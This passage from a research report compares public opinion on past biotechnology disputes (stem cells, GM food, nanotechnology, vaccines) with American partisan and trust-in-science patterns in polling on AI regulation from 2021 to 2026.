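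Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on November 3, taking seven Senate seats from Republicans. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the AI industry's campaign against regulation, but Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost. A Republican who wanted stronger safeguards also struggled, so the results reflect Trump's standing more than opinion on AI rules. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) also found that the winning Democrats had no single mandate on AI.

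The election does change who can send signals. Democrats will be able to hold hearings and bring AI bills to a vote, and Trump will be able to veto them. George W. Bush vetoed stem cell funding bills in 2006 and 2007, after the parties had already divided on the issue, but Trump could veto an AI safety bill before the parties have divided on AI safety.

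## Trust in science as a predictor of biotechnology opinion

People often form a view of a new technology before any party leader has taken a position on it. In General Social Survey data from 2006 and 2010, trust in science was the most consistent predictor of those views, even on GM food and nanotechnology, where ideology made no detectable difference.

### Why trust matters when party does not

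Few people can check whether a modified corn plant is safe to eat, so most have to decide whether to believe those who have checked. The review *Building public trust and acceptance towards spray-on RNAi biopesticides* lists a Western Washington University survey which found that people rely on trust to judge hazards they know nothing about. That survey covered only 91 people, but a Swiss survey of 693 people in the same review also linked trust to acceptance of gene technology, though indirectly. According to *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), most researchers assume that trust affects how large the risks and benefits seem, which in turn affects acceptance.

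Drummond and Fischhoff found that trust in science still predicted opinion on biotechnology after they held education constant, and they found no sign that the link was stronger or weaker among better-educated people. This is probably because a degree does not remove the need to trust someone, since a lawyer is no more able to test a corn plant than a bus driver is.

Information has some effect on opinion apart from trust in science. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*, a 2015 review, describes experimental auctions in three American states, Britain and France. Many participants had a better opinion of GM food after learning about its benefits, but those who already disliked genetic modification were less willing to accept the new information.

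Trust in science also predicts approval of a product more strongly than willingness to buy it. In *Understanding Acceptance of Genome-Edited Crops and Foods*, Paleologo, Lanubile and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers from 815 Italian adults. Each one-standard-deviation rise in trust in science went with a 0.58 rise in favorable attitudes to genome editing, and each such rise in attitudes went with a 0.58 rise in willingness to buy the food. Multiplying the two gives an effect of trust on willingness to buy, through attitudes, of about 0.34. But among people with the same attitudes, the more trusting were slightly less willing to buy (−0.14), so the total effect was only about 0.20. The negative figure may partly result from including two closely related attitudes in one model.

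Trust in science could predict opinion on biotechnology without dividing the parties because both parties contained many distrustful people. *Representation in science and trust in scientists in the USA* (Druckman, Ognyanova et al., 2025) reports that women, Black people, rural residents, religious people and people with less education or money have trusted scientists less than others for 50 years. Some of those groups lean Democratic and others lean Republican.

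### Conservatives and liberals move apart

Political differences in trust in science were small for decades and then grew quickly. *Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States* (Milkoreit and Smith, 2024) uses General Social Survey answers from 42,364 people between 1972 and 2022 to estimate the probability each year that a liberal, a moderate or a conservative would have "a great deal" of confidence in the scientific community. It adjusts for age, birth year, gender, ethnicity and education.

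Trust in science rose and fell together among liberals and conservatives until the 1990s, when it began to diverge. Both groups still stayed roughly between 35% and 55% until 2018. The gap was 15 points in 2016, with liberals at 52% and conservatives at 37%. By 2022 it was 30 points, with liberals at 60% and conservatives at 30%. Over those six years, trust rose among liberals about as much as it fell among conservatives.

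Part of the jump could come from a change in how the survey worked. Liberals peaked at 72% in 2021, the year the General Social Survey began interviewing people online. However, Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026), in *Public opinion trends in American society*, found the same general trends in the survey's confidence questions when they used only face-to-face interviews. The Pew Research Center, which uses a different sample and question, also found a much wider gap after 2019. These are the shares with a great deal of confidence that scientists act in the public's best interests:

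| | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 43% | 27% | 16 points |
| April 2020 | 52% | 27% | 25 points |
| November 2020 | 55% | 22% | 33 points |
| December 2021 | 43% | 13% | 30 points |
| October 2023 | 37% | 11% | 26 points |
| October 2025 | 44% | 13% | 31 points |

Democrats' confidence in science rose early in the pandemic and then fell back, while Republicans' confidence halved and stayed low. Liberals' gains in the General Social Survey may therefore be less lasting than conservatives' losses.

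Milkoreit and Smith consider several causes, including the first Trump administration's treatment of scientific agencies, the pandemic, and a longer conservative campaign against government. They think none fully explains the pattern, particularly the rise in trust among liberals. The pandemic best explains the timing of the fall in Republican trust, most of which happened between April 2020 and December 2021, but it cannot explain a drift that began in the 1990s.

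They also left open whether the change would last, because earlier swings in trust had never lasted more than two or three years. Pew's gap has lasted nearly four years since December 2021, through a change of president.

### What the overlap does to a forecast

According to Druckman and Brocheux's study, Republicans and Democrats fifty years ago differed mainly in their confidence in business and labor. They now also differ in their confidence in science, education and organized religion. Differing trust in science can therefore help divide the parties over a new technology before any politician mentions it.

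How much it divides them depends on how far apart the parties are in trust and how strongly trust affects opinion. In the 2006 data, one step up the three-step trust scale raised a typical person's probability of being willing to eat GM food by about 9 points. Suppose that 30 points more liberals than conservatives answer "a great deal" instead of "only some". The resulting difference in willingness is:

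0.30 × 9 = 2.7 points

Most surveys would miss a gap that small. But in Renner and colleagues' survey on gene editing, people with high and low regard for science were 40 points apart on federal funding. If the parties differed by 30 points in the share of people with high rather than low regard, that would produce a 12-point party gap on funding, about half the gap the survey found. Both calculations are rough and assume that trust causes the opinion, but they suggest that falling Republican trust need not make every new product a party issue.

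The overlap also makes regressions harder to interpret. If loyalty to the Republican Party now lowers trust in science, controlling for trust hides part of the party's effect. Education complicates this further because it is associated with higher trust only among Democrats. Among Democrats, 56% of college graduates and 37% of others have a great deal of confidence in scientists, compared with about 14% of Republicans with or without a degree.

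Trust in science adds information that party affiliation does not. Most Republicans still told Pew that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, so a forecast that treated all Republicans as distrustful would be wrong about most of them.

### Products and warnings

*Production science* creates products, while *impact science* studies the harm products do to health or the environment. In *The influence of political ideology on trust in science*, McCright, Dentzman and colleagues (2013) argued that conservatives mainly distrust impact science rather than science in general. Their study of 798 people found that conservatives had more faith in food scientists, industrial chemists and petroleum geologists than in scientists who work on public health or the environment, according to the University of Florida's *Why Do Science Issues Seem to Divide us Along Party Lines*. Conservatives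 trusted impact scientists somewhat less than liberals did and production scientists slightly more.

McCright and colleagues argue that many conservatives distrust impact science because it tends to produce reasons to regulate the industrial economy, which they want to protect. On this account, a conservative could welcome a new pesticide but doubt the evidence that it kills bees.

Later research supports a weaker version of the claim. Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2025), in *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA*, asked 7,800 Americans about 35 kinds of scientist. Liberals trusted most of them more than conservatives did, or all 35 according to the University of Amsterdam's *Conservative Americans consistently distrust science* (2025). The gap was widest for climate scientists, medical researchers and social scientists, and narrower for applied scientists such as industrial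 chemists. Gligorić and colleagues also showed conservatives one of five short messages meant to raise trust, including one about scientists creating jobs, but none of the messages raised it.

Gligorić and colleagues found some exceptions in an earlier online pilot for the same project, which surveyed 2,780 Americans in May 2022. Conservatives trusted computer scientists and economists more than liberals did, and the two groups trusted pharmacologists equally.

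Dolan (2025) reports in *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives, but expert labels still matter* that Rodrigo Reyes Cordova's experiment with 1,054 Americans found the same overall pattern. Conservatives trusted every type of expert less than liberals did, but the gap was smaller for production experts, such as economists and agricultural scientists, than for impact experts, such as sociologists and environmental scientists. Liberals also rated a claim about GM food as more accurate than conservatives did. Naming a production or impact expert as the claim's source made no consistent difference.

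Conservatives therefore still distrust impact science most, but the slight preference for production scientists that McCright and colleagues found has mostly disappeared. The two categories also fit medicine badly. Medical researchers develop vaccines, which are products, yet the partisan gap in trust in these researchers is among the widest, probably because many of them also recommended restrictions on businesses and daily life during the pandemic.

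### Right-wing and populist distrust in Europe

Conservatives may doubt a scientific claim because it conflicts with their politics, or because they distrust the institutions behind it. These reasons are hard to separate in American surveys, since people with either one may vote Republican. Europe has more parties, including populist ones that claim to speak for ordinary people against a corrupt elite.

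*A four-level model of political polarization over science* (Rekker, 2025) used a survey of 5,306 people in ten European countries. Respondents rated their trust in institutions such as parliament and the police, in science as a whole, in six research fields and in six statements by scientists. They also placed themselves on a left-right scale. Country experts had scored how populist each party was, and Rekker gave each respondent the score of the party they had voted for.

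Rekker then fitted a structural equation model in which general trust influences specific trust. Each number below is the change in trust, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation move to the right or toward a more populist party, among people with the same trust at the more general levels. Daggers again mark results that were not significant.

| Trust in | Further right | More populist party |
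|---|---|---|
| Political and legal institutions | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| Science as a whole | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Environmental science | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Agricultural science | 0.08 | 0.02 † |
| The claim that humans are changing the climate | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| The claim that GM crops are productive and safe | 0.05 | 0.00 † |

Populist voters' distrust of science mostly followed from their distrust of institutions. Right-wing voters distrusted institutions only slightly more than left-wing voters did, but they trusted science less, and environmental science and its findings even less.

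The GM result helps explain why opinion on GM food rarely divides left from right. Right-wing people were slightly more likely to believe the GM claim than left-wing people with equal trust in science and institutions. But they also had less general trust, which made them less likely to believe any scientific claim. These effects partly offset each other. Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives about 0.06 for the first and −0.03 for the second, which sum to the raw correlation of 0.03.

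Drummond and Fischhoff, whose American sample was much smaller, could easily have missed an effect this small.

Rekker's survey measured nearly everything only once, so it cannot prove that distrust spreads from the general to the specific. It also pooled the ten countries, though in Belgium right-wing people trusted science slightly more than left-wing people. Still, the distinction is useful for the United States. A Republican who likes industry and one who distrusts all elites may both report low trust in scientists, but they could easily disagree about a new product made by a large company.

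Few people reject scientific authority altogether, at least in Switzerland. *Who supports science-related populism?* (Mede, Schäfer and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 1,050 Swiss residents. Only 2.8% held all four beliefs that the study required to count someone as populist about science: that ordinary people are virtuous, that scientists are self-serving, that the public should influence research, and that common sense should outrank scientific studies. Left-leaning people were slightly less likely than moderates to hold such views. Support for common sense over studies was much more widespread, averaging just above the midpoint of a five-point scale. A question about trust would not identify people who think scientists are honest but still want others to make the decisions.

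### Does the question measure trust in science?

The General Social Survey includes its question about the scientific community alongside others about Congress, banks and the press, so the answers could reflect a person's feelings about institutions in general. *The surprising truth about trust in science* describes the recent American decline as part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. In Rekker's data, trust in institutions and trust in science correlated at 0.35, so each accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. This suggests that general distrust is only part of what such questions measure.

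Politics also affects what people say about scientists. *Explaining polarized trust in scientists* (Altenmüller, Wingen and Schulte, 2024) proposes that people trust scientists whose politics seem to match their own, and many people assume that scientists are liberal. Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024) reports that Democrats are far more likely than Republicans to want scientists to take an active part in policy debates. The way surveys measure politics matters too. Cologna and colleagues found a link between trust and politics in the United States, but it disappeared when people placed themselves on a left-right scale instead of a liberal-conservative one.

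Yet confidence in scientists does not simply follow the party in power. It barely moved in either party between October 2024 and October 2025, even though Trump replaced Biden in that period. By contrast, between 2023 and 2025 the share of people who told Pew that the country was losing ground in science rose by 28 points among Democrats and fell by 12 among Republicans.

In 2006, trust in science predicted willingness to eat GM food better than ideology did, so trust questions must have measured something besides politics. It is less certain that they still do, because trust and party overlap much more now. Repeating the 2006 question would show whether trust still predicts opinion among people of the same party.

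### When scientists both build and warn

Trust in scientists can lead people to accept a recommendation only if they know what scientists recommend. Few Americans realized how widely scientists agreed that GM food was safe, so someone who trusted scientists could still avoid it, thinking scientists would approve of that choice.

When scientists disagree, people can choose whom to believe. *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* found that people place too much trust in experts who share their politics and too little in those who do not, whatever the experts' qualifications. The paper suggests that every side of an issue without a scientific consensus would have experts who share its politics. Two people with equal trust in science could then reach opposite conclusions.

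The people who build a technology may also warn about it, as biologists did with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Someone who trusted those biologists had reason to support both the research and the restrictions on it. Analysts using a survey that asked only about the research would have mistaken that person for an opponent of regulation.

Trust may also depend on who pays the scientists. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* cites research showing that people view publicly funded scientists more favorably than privately funded ones. In *Endorsement of scientific norms among non-scientists*, a German experiment with 1,007 people, Schug, Bilandzic and Kinnebrock (2025) found that people hold scientists in controversial fields to stricter standards, which include working without regard to personal gain. A company scientist who warns about the company's own product may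 seem unusually honest, because the warning could hurt sales, or may seem to be advertising how powerful the product is. Many researchers who warn about frontier AI work for the companies that build it, so a survey on AI would have to ask which scientists people trust and what they think motivates those scientists.

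## What the biotechnology cases predict for AI

Stem cells, genetically modified food and vaccines each produced a different pattern of opinion. AI raises several policy questions, so it could produce all three patterns. Opinion on testing rules could follow one, and opinion on AI-designed changes to human genes could follow another.

### Three patterns

The stem cell dispute shows how a religious divide can become a party divide. This requires a question that religious groups already organize around, a visible decision by a national leader, and a rival candidate who campaigns against that decision. The religious gap appears in surveys first. On stem cells, it was already wide in 2002, two years before the party gap widened. This pattern may be especially American. *Religion and the public ethics of stem-cell research* (Allum, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2017), which used surveys from 2005,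 found that views on whether the research was morally acceptable had more influence in the United States than in Canada or Europe.

GM food is the model for a dispute that does not divide the parties. Distrust of the industry was common in both parties, both had farming interests that wanted the product, and consumers could avoid GM food without a new law. Kuzma (2018), *Regulating Gene Edited Crops*, reports that 46% of American consumers said they actively avoided GM ingredients, and that sales of food labeled non-GM rose from $12.9 billion in 2012 to $21.2 billion in 2016. A survey shows this pattern when many people object, the gap between the parties is under about five points, and opinion differs clearly between people who trust the institutions in charge and people who do not.

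Vaccines are the model for an issue that divides the parties late. Distrust of the relevant experts grows in one party, and then the parties fight over a government requirement. In polls, the party gap on a question stays small for years and then widens. Pollsters can detect this only if they keep asking the same question, and *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI opinion research, found a lack of high-quality tracking studies.

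A small party gap in one poll fits all three patterns, because the party gaps on stem cells and vaccines also started small. The religious gap is more informative. If it is wide while the party gap is small, AI may follow the stem cell pattern. If both are small, the best clue is whether the parties' trust in the relevant experts is diverging.

### Predictions for six AI policies

The table predicts how support for six measures will vary with conservatism, religiosity and trust in science. A plus means that people higher on a trait are more likely to support the measure than people who are lower on it but alike on the other two. A minus means they are less likely to, and 0 means a difference of under five points. All 18 signs are inferences from the biotechnology disputes. A question mark flags the 13 that have no close precedent in a biotechnology survey.

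| Measure | Conservatism | Religiosity | Trust in science | What would change the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required safety tests by independent experts before release | 0? | 0? | +? | A presidential nominee campaigns against testing (conservatism becomes −) |
| Making companies liable for harm | −? | 0? | 0? | Republican leaders back lawsuits against AI companies (conservatism becomes 0) |
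| Limits on developing frontier AI | − | + | 0? | Most leading AI scientists call for the same limit (trust becomes +) |
| A ban on AI companions for children | 0? | +? | 0? | The rule places demands on parents (conservatism becomes −) |
| Legal personhood for AI | 0? | −? | 0? | Prominent Democrats endorse it (conservatism becomes −) |
| Allowing the use of AI to alter human genes or brains | − | − | + | Republican leaders champion it as medical progress (conservatism becomes 0) |

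AI safety testing resembles the labeling of genetically modified food in that it does not ban the product, and voters in both parties distrust the companies. The prediction assumes that independent experts run the tests. If a federal agency ran them, conservatives should support testing less than liberals do, because Republicans worried more than Democrats that government would go too far in regulating gene editing.

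That gene editing result also explains the minus on limits to AI development. Religiosity has a plus there because religious Americans were warier of nanotechnology and less willing to eat GM food. Trust in science made people more accepting of biotechnology products, but many AI scientists are warning about their own field, so trust could work in either direction and the two effects may cancel out.

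On liability, the closest precedent is Colorado's 2021 insurance bill, which passed on a party-line vote.

The dispute over Texas's HPV vaccine order is a useful warning about regulating AI companions, although no biotechnology product resembles them. Many religious conservatives wanted to protect children from sex and wanted parents to decide about the vaccine. A ban aimed at companies would appeal to the wish to protect children, but conservatives could oppose a rule that required parents to prove their child's age.

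Personhood for AI probably resembles human cloning, which divided religious from secular people but hardly divided the parties. When almost everyone gives the same answer to a question, the parties can't differ much on it.

The predictions on altering humans come almost directly from surveys on gene editing. Religious people were much more opposed when the question mentioned testing on embryos, and using AI to design the changes would not remove that objection. The surveys did not control for party or ideology, so the separate effect of each factor is less certain than the predicted signs suggest.

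The predicted effects of trust may also fade. The National Science Board's *The relationship between general and specific attitudes about S&T* (2018) reports that general views of science were slightly more closely related to opinions on nanotechnology than on GM food or nuclear power. The board suggests that people fall back on their general view of science when a technology is new to them. As AI becomes familiar, people should increasingly judge it by experience.

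### What earlier forecasters expected

In 2017, Axios' *Could robots make us even more polarized?* reported two professors' views on the question in its title. Dan Kahan of Yale, who had run the HPV vaccine experiment, had found that more conservative people were slightly more concerned about AI's risks. He called AI a "wild card" and did not think polarization was an immediate worry. Hans Noel of Georgetown thought new issues usually get drawn into party or ideological debates, or excite nobody. Both thought it was hard to predict who would take which side.

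Kahan's finding seems to conflict with the negative association between conservatism and support for limits on AI development, but people can worry about a technology and still oppose government rules for it. For example, a conservative may fear AI but fear federal regulators more.

GM food is an awkward case for Noel's rule because many people distrusted it, but the parties never divided over it. Noel could answer that few people cared strongly about the issue. But an issue can matter to many shoppers and companies even if few people care strongly about it, and much of AI policy may turn out that way.

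*What is the "science of science communication"?* (Kahan, 2015) starts from nearly the opposite assumption to Noel's. Kahan argued that the issues on which cultural groups do not polarize, such as artificial sweeteners, medical X-rays and the magnetic fields of power lines, vastly outnumber those on which they do. In this account, polarization happens when a position on a factual question becomes a badge of loyalty to a group.

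The two claims are compatible if they describe different sets of issues. Congress had little reason to act on most of Kahan's quiet issues, whereas AI has already led to presidential orders, state laws and election spending. Noel's expectation is therefore the better guide for AI policies that reach national politics, and Kahan's is better for most of the rest. The badge explanation is less useful for forecasting because no one can tell that an issue has become a badge until it has already divided people.

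*Genetically Modified Organisms*, a Stanford essay on AI governance, treats GM technology as a warning. It opens by describing a technology that most scientists and policy elites consider safe, that some commentators fear could cause a planet-wide catastrophe, and that has long featured in science fiction. The description is meant to sound like AI, but the part about scientists fits poorly, since many AI researchers are worried. For forecasting party divisions, the comparison mainly shows that a public backlash can arise without a party behind it.

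### The nanotechnology forecast

Before making those remarks about AI, Kahan had helped forecast opinion on another young technology, nanotechnology. Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested whether information would make Americans more favorable to it or divide them in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008). The journal version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, appeared in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2009.

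There was some reason to expect information to help, because 81% of people who had already heard some or a lot about nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing.

In December 2006 the researchers surveyed 1,862 adults online. About 1,500 read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its possible benefits, such as new treatments for disease, and one on its possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then rated nanotechnology from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

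The researchers also measured people's cultural outlook. Individualists dislike restraints on markets and private choices, while communitarians are more suspicious of the pursuit of self-interest. Hierarchs are comfortable with authority and rank, while egalitarians resent inequality. Each gap below is the first group's average score minus the second's, so a positive number means the first group saw more benefit.

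| Gap | Definition only | With information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists minus egalitarian communitarians | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Individualists minus communitarians | −0.08 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Conservatives minus liberals | −0.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Republicans minus Democrats | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| White minus Black Americans | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.39 |

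Information hardly changed the overall average (2.66 without it and 2.65 with it), but it moved cultural groups apart. The changes were small on a scale that spans three points. Kahan and colleagues used one-sided tests, which make it easier for a result in the predicted direction to count as significant. The party change was too small to be significant even on those tests.

The team went further in its public statements. In the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*, researcher John Gastil said it was fair to expect that once nanotechnology became more prominent, attitudes might divide as they had on nuclear power or climate change. The project's director, David Rejeski, warned that the window for reaching the public before polarization was "closing fast". Don Braman, another researcher, stressed that division was not inevitable.

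Nanotechnology never became prominent. In 2006, 10% of Americans said they had heard a lot about it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Public Awareness of Nanotechnology Continues to Dwindle*, and in a later Harris poll only 5% did. In a 2014 survey of 851 adults, 74% considered themselves uninformed about it (Rose 2015, *Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology*).

The General Social Survey asked about the technology four times. These figures come from the National Science Board's *Public assessment of the benefits and harms of nanotechnology, by respondent characteristic* (2018):

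| | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits greater | 40% | 39% | 37% | 50% |
| About equal | 19% | 13% | 9% | 10% |
| Harmful results greater | 9% | 9% | 11% | 18% |
| Don't know | 32% | 40% | 43% | 21% |

Between 2010 and 2016, as many people formed an opinion, both the share expecting more benefits and the share expecting more harm grew. Those expecting more benefits still outnumbered the others by nearly three to one. In Rose's survey the two groups were almost equal, at 36% and 35%. That survey asked people to rate risks and benefits on separate scales instead of choosing between them, so the difference in results may come mostly from the method.

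Neither source breaks its results down by party, so they cannot rule out a party divide after 2010. The other evidence points against a large one. Drummond and Fischhoff found no detectable link with ideology in the 2006 and 2010 data. *Envisioning Emerging Nanotechnologies* (Priest, Lane and colleagues, 2011) reports little sign of polarization among a panel of South Carolinians over three years, although the panel began with only 76 people and was not randomly selected. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* (Besley, 2010), a review of earlier surveys, found that conservatives were sometimes more positive than liberals, but that general attitudes to science were among the most consistent predictors of opinion.

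Kahan and colleagues may have been right about what happens when people learn about a new technology, but the experiment could not show whether most people would ever learn about this one. The public paid too little attention to the technology for later surveys to test their prediction, but the more urgent public warning was wrong.

AI has the public attention that nanotechnology lacked, so the nanotechnology experiment is more relevant to it. Cultural outlook also seems to matter for AI. *What governs attitudes towards AI* used a survey of 3,524 American adults and found that individualism and egalitarianism were among the important influences on attitudes. But a forecaster relying on the experiment would have expected conservatives to be less worried about AI than liberals, while Kahan's later data showed them slightly more worried, which suggests that people do not necessarily carry their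 attitudes from one technology to the next.

### Could anyone have predicted the vaccine divide?

In 2019, Pew's surveys found only a small gap between the parties on school vaccine requirements, so a forecaster would have had little reason to expect a wide one. The gap quadrupled over the next four years.

There were some warning signs in other data. Democrats already trusted scientists more than Republicans did. The HPV vaccine had divided people by cultural outlook, and Kahan listed it in 2015 alongside climate change and nuclear waste as a subject of lasting conflict. From these facts, a careful forecaster could have predicted that if government required a new vaccine and the parties fought over the requirement, Republicans would turn against vaccine requirements more than Democrats would. That forecast would have been right about the direction, but it would not have included the timing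 of the fight or the size of the gap.

A forecaster who looked only at party leaders' positions would have done worse, because Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats about a COVID-19 vaccine even while Trump was promoting one.

A dispute over a new vaccine for adults changed opinion on decades-old vaccines for schoolchildren, which would also have been hard to foresee. The table treats the six AI policies separately, but a bitter fight over one could similarly change how partisans see the others.

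### Too few cases, chosen in hindsight

Five biotechnology disputes are a very small sample from which to draw general rules. The stem cell pattern alone has three yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in eight ways, so five disputes cannot include an example of every combination. Anyone who knows how a handful of disputes ended can find conditions that seem to explain them. Gene editing already fits the stem cell pattern badly, because it divides the parties without a presidential campaign over it.

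The prediction also depends on which disputes are chosen. People remember stem cells and vaccines because they became controversial, and easily overlook technologies that caused no trouble. Different examples would also suggest different conditions. Issues in Science and Technology drew lessons for AI from nuclear secrecy, recombinant DNA and the polygraph, and a forecaster who started from those three might not have considered religion.

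These are good reasons to have only moderate confidence in the predictions, but not to avoid making them. A forecast that names a group, a direction and a condition can be proved wrong, however it was made. Someone who guessed each of the table's 18 signs at random from plus, minus and 0 would get 6 right on average, and 10 or more right only about 4% of the time. The true chance of a score that high by luck is greater, because the signs are not independent. An event that sets conservatives against one AI rule will probably set them against others.

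Random guessing is also a weak baseline. A better one is to predict no difference every time, since most technologies do not divide people much. Nine of the table's signs match that baseline, so the table is useful only if the other nine, the pluses and minuses, turn out to be mostly right.

A conditional forecast can never be proved wrong if the forecaster can always find a missing condition. After nanotechnology failed to divide the public, for example, its forecasters could fairly say that it had never become prominent. The only acceptable excuses here are therefore the events in the table's last column. If conservatives come to oppose independent testing by more than five points and no presidential nominee has campaigned against it, the prediction has failed.

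Poll questions also need careful wording. Dreksler and colleagues warn that answers about AI depend heavily on how a question is framed and which use of AI it describes. A pollster could make the prediction about testing hold or fail just by changing "independent experts" to "the federal government" in the question.

AI polls existed before the biotechnology cases were used to make the table of predictions, so a match with surveys from 2021 to 2026 is weaker evidence than a match with future surveys would be. Agreement with the existing surveys can show that the biotechnology record is consistent with opinion on AI, but polls taken after 2026 will be the first real test of the forecast.

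## Opinion on AI by party and ideology, 2021 to 2026

In May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, conservatives were warier of AI than liberals but also less willing to have the government regulate it. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) reports this finding from a survey that asked American adults whether they and society would benefit from AI, whether people should use it, and whether the government should regulate it. Respondents placed themselves on a five-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative and answered questions measuring individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and skepticism about technology.

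Conservatives expected less benefit from AI than liberals did and were generally less supportive of using it, but they were more supportive of autonomous weapons and of AI that predicts where crime will occur.

Values mattered more than expected benefits for views on regulation. The model explained about 20% of the variation in support for government regulation, compared with 19% when the researchers removed the influence of expected benefits and 8% when they removed that of the four values. The researchers assumed that values shape opinions about AI and not the reverse, which is reasonable for a technology few people had thought much about in 2021.

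### Worry moves from Republicans to Democrats

Anderson and Bishop track responses since 2021 to Pew's question about whether people are more concerned or excited about AI. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Among Republicans, the share fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025, closing a 13-point gap between the parties. Republicans were also the more concerned party in 2021. Their share that year was probably a little over 40%, since 37% of all adults were more concerned than excited.

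Fifteen points of the 20-point rise among Democrats came between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president, so dislike of Trump cannot explain most of the rise. The arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a more likely cause.

In 2026, polls that asked about worry in other ways found Democrats more worried than Republicans:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, June) | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
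| Somewhat or mostly concerned about AI's risks (AI Policy Institute, June) | 61% | 52% | 9 points |
| Mostly concerned about AI's risks (same question) | 40% | 28% | 12 points |
| More anxious than hopeful about AI (Navigator Research, October) | 46% | 34% | 12 points |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |

The figures come from YouGov (2026), the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

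The gap between the parties is widest when only the strongest answer is counted. In AI Policy Institute polling, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to say they were "somewhat" concerned, and much less likely to say "mostly". Many Republicans seem to share the concern but feel it less strongly.

YouGov's September poll ran in the same month that Trump called AI's dangers a hoax. The 24-point gap is the first result here that looks like the effect of a party signal, but one poll cannot show that Trump caused it.

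### Confidence in government changes sides

Views of the government's ability to regulate AI changed much faster than worry about AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) compares answers from 2024 with those of 5,119 adults in February 2026. In this table, a positive gap means more Democrats than Republicans lacked confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone | Party gap |
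|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively, 2024 | 54% | 70% | 62% | −16 points |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively, 2026 | 74% | 61% | 67% | 13 points |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% | −1 point |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 2026 | 65% | 53% | 59% | 12 points |

The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' confidence in government shifted by 29 points in less than two years, as Democrats' confidence fell 20 points and Republicans' rose nine. With a sample this large, chance could explain only a few points of that shift.

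The parties moved in opposite directions on companies, but overall opinion did not change. In both years, 59% of Americans lacked confidence in them, because a seven-point fall among Republicans offset a six-point rise among Democrats. In a Fox News poll from early 2026, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. That share had barely changed since 2023, but the parties could still have switched positions, as they did in Pew's data.

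Republicans and Democrats also moved further apart in their views of some AI companies. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May on the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks well-known companies by reputation. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Anthropic, which joined the ranking in 2026, had a gap of only 1 point. Earlier that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

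### Majorities in both parties want rules

While confidence shifted from one party to the other, most people in both parties still wanted more regulation. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. By the summer the Republican share had risen to 58%, though a change that small could be due to chance.

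The figure for independents depends on who is counted as independent. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center republished the spring interviews in August, the share of independents saying "too little" was 61% instead of 72%. The center had counted people who had not named a party as independents, which increased the group from 115 people to 162. The figures for Democrats and Republicans stayed the same.

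In answering Annenberg's question, people also judge the government of the day. A Republican who wants strict rules for AI companies but thinks Trump is handling the matter well could answer "about the right amount". In the spring, 38% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats gave that answer. The party gap on the question, 24 points in the spring and 22 in the summer, therefore probably overstates how much the parties disagree about rules.

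Party gaps are smaller on questions about what people want. In October, Navigator Research found that 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted more regulation of AI. Overall, 66% wanted more, up six points since December 2025, and only 12% wanted less. The Fox News poll of May 2026 found a six-point party gap on putting the public interest before innovation. In the same poll, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

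Other polls show the same level of support but do not give figures by party. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September 2026 that 64% of likely voters thought the government needed to regulate AI, up from 61% in March. In October, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026)).

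### Regulating AI and regulating business

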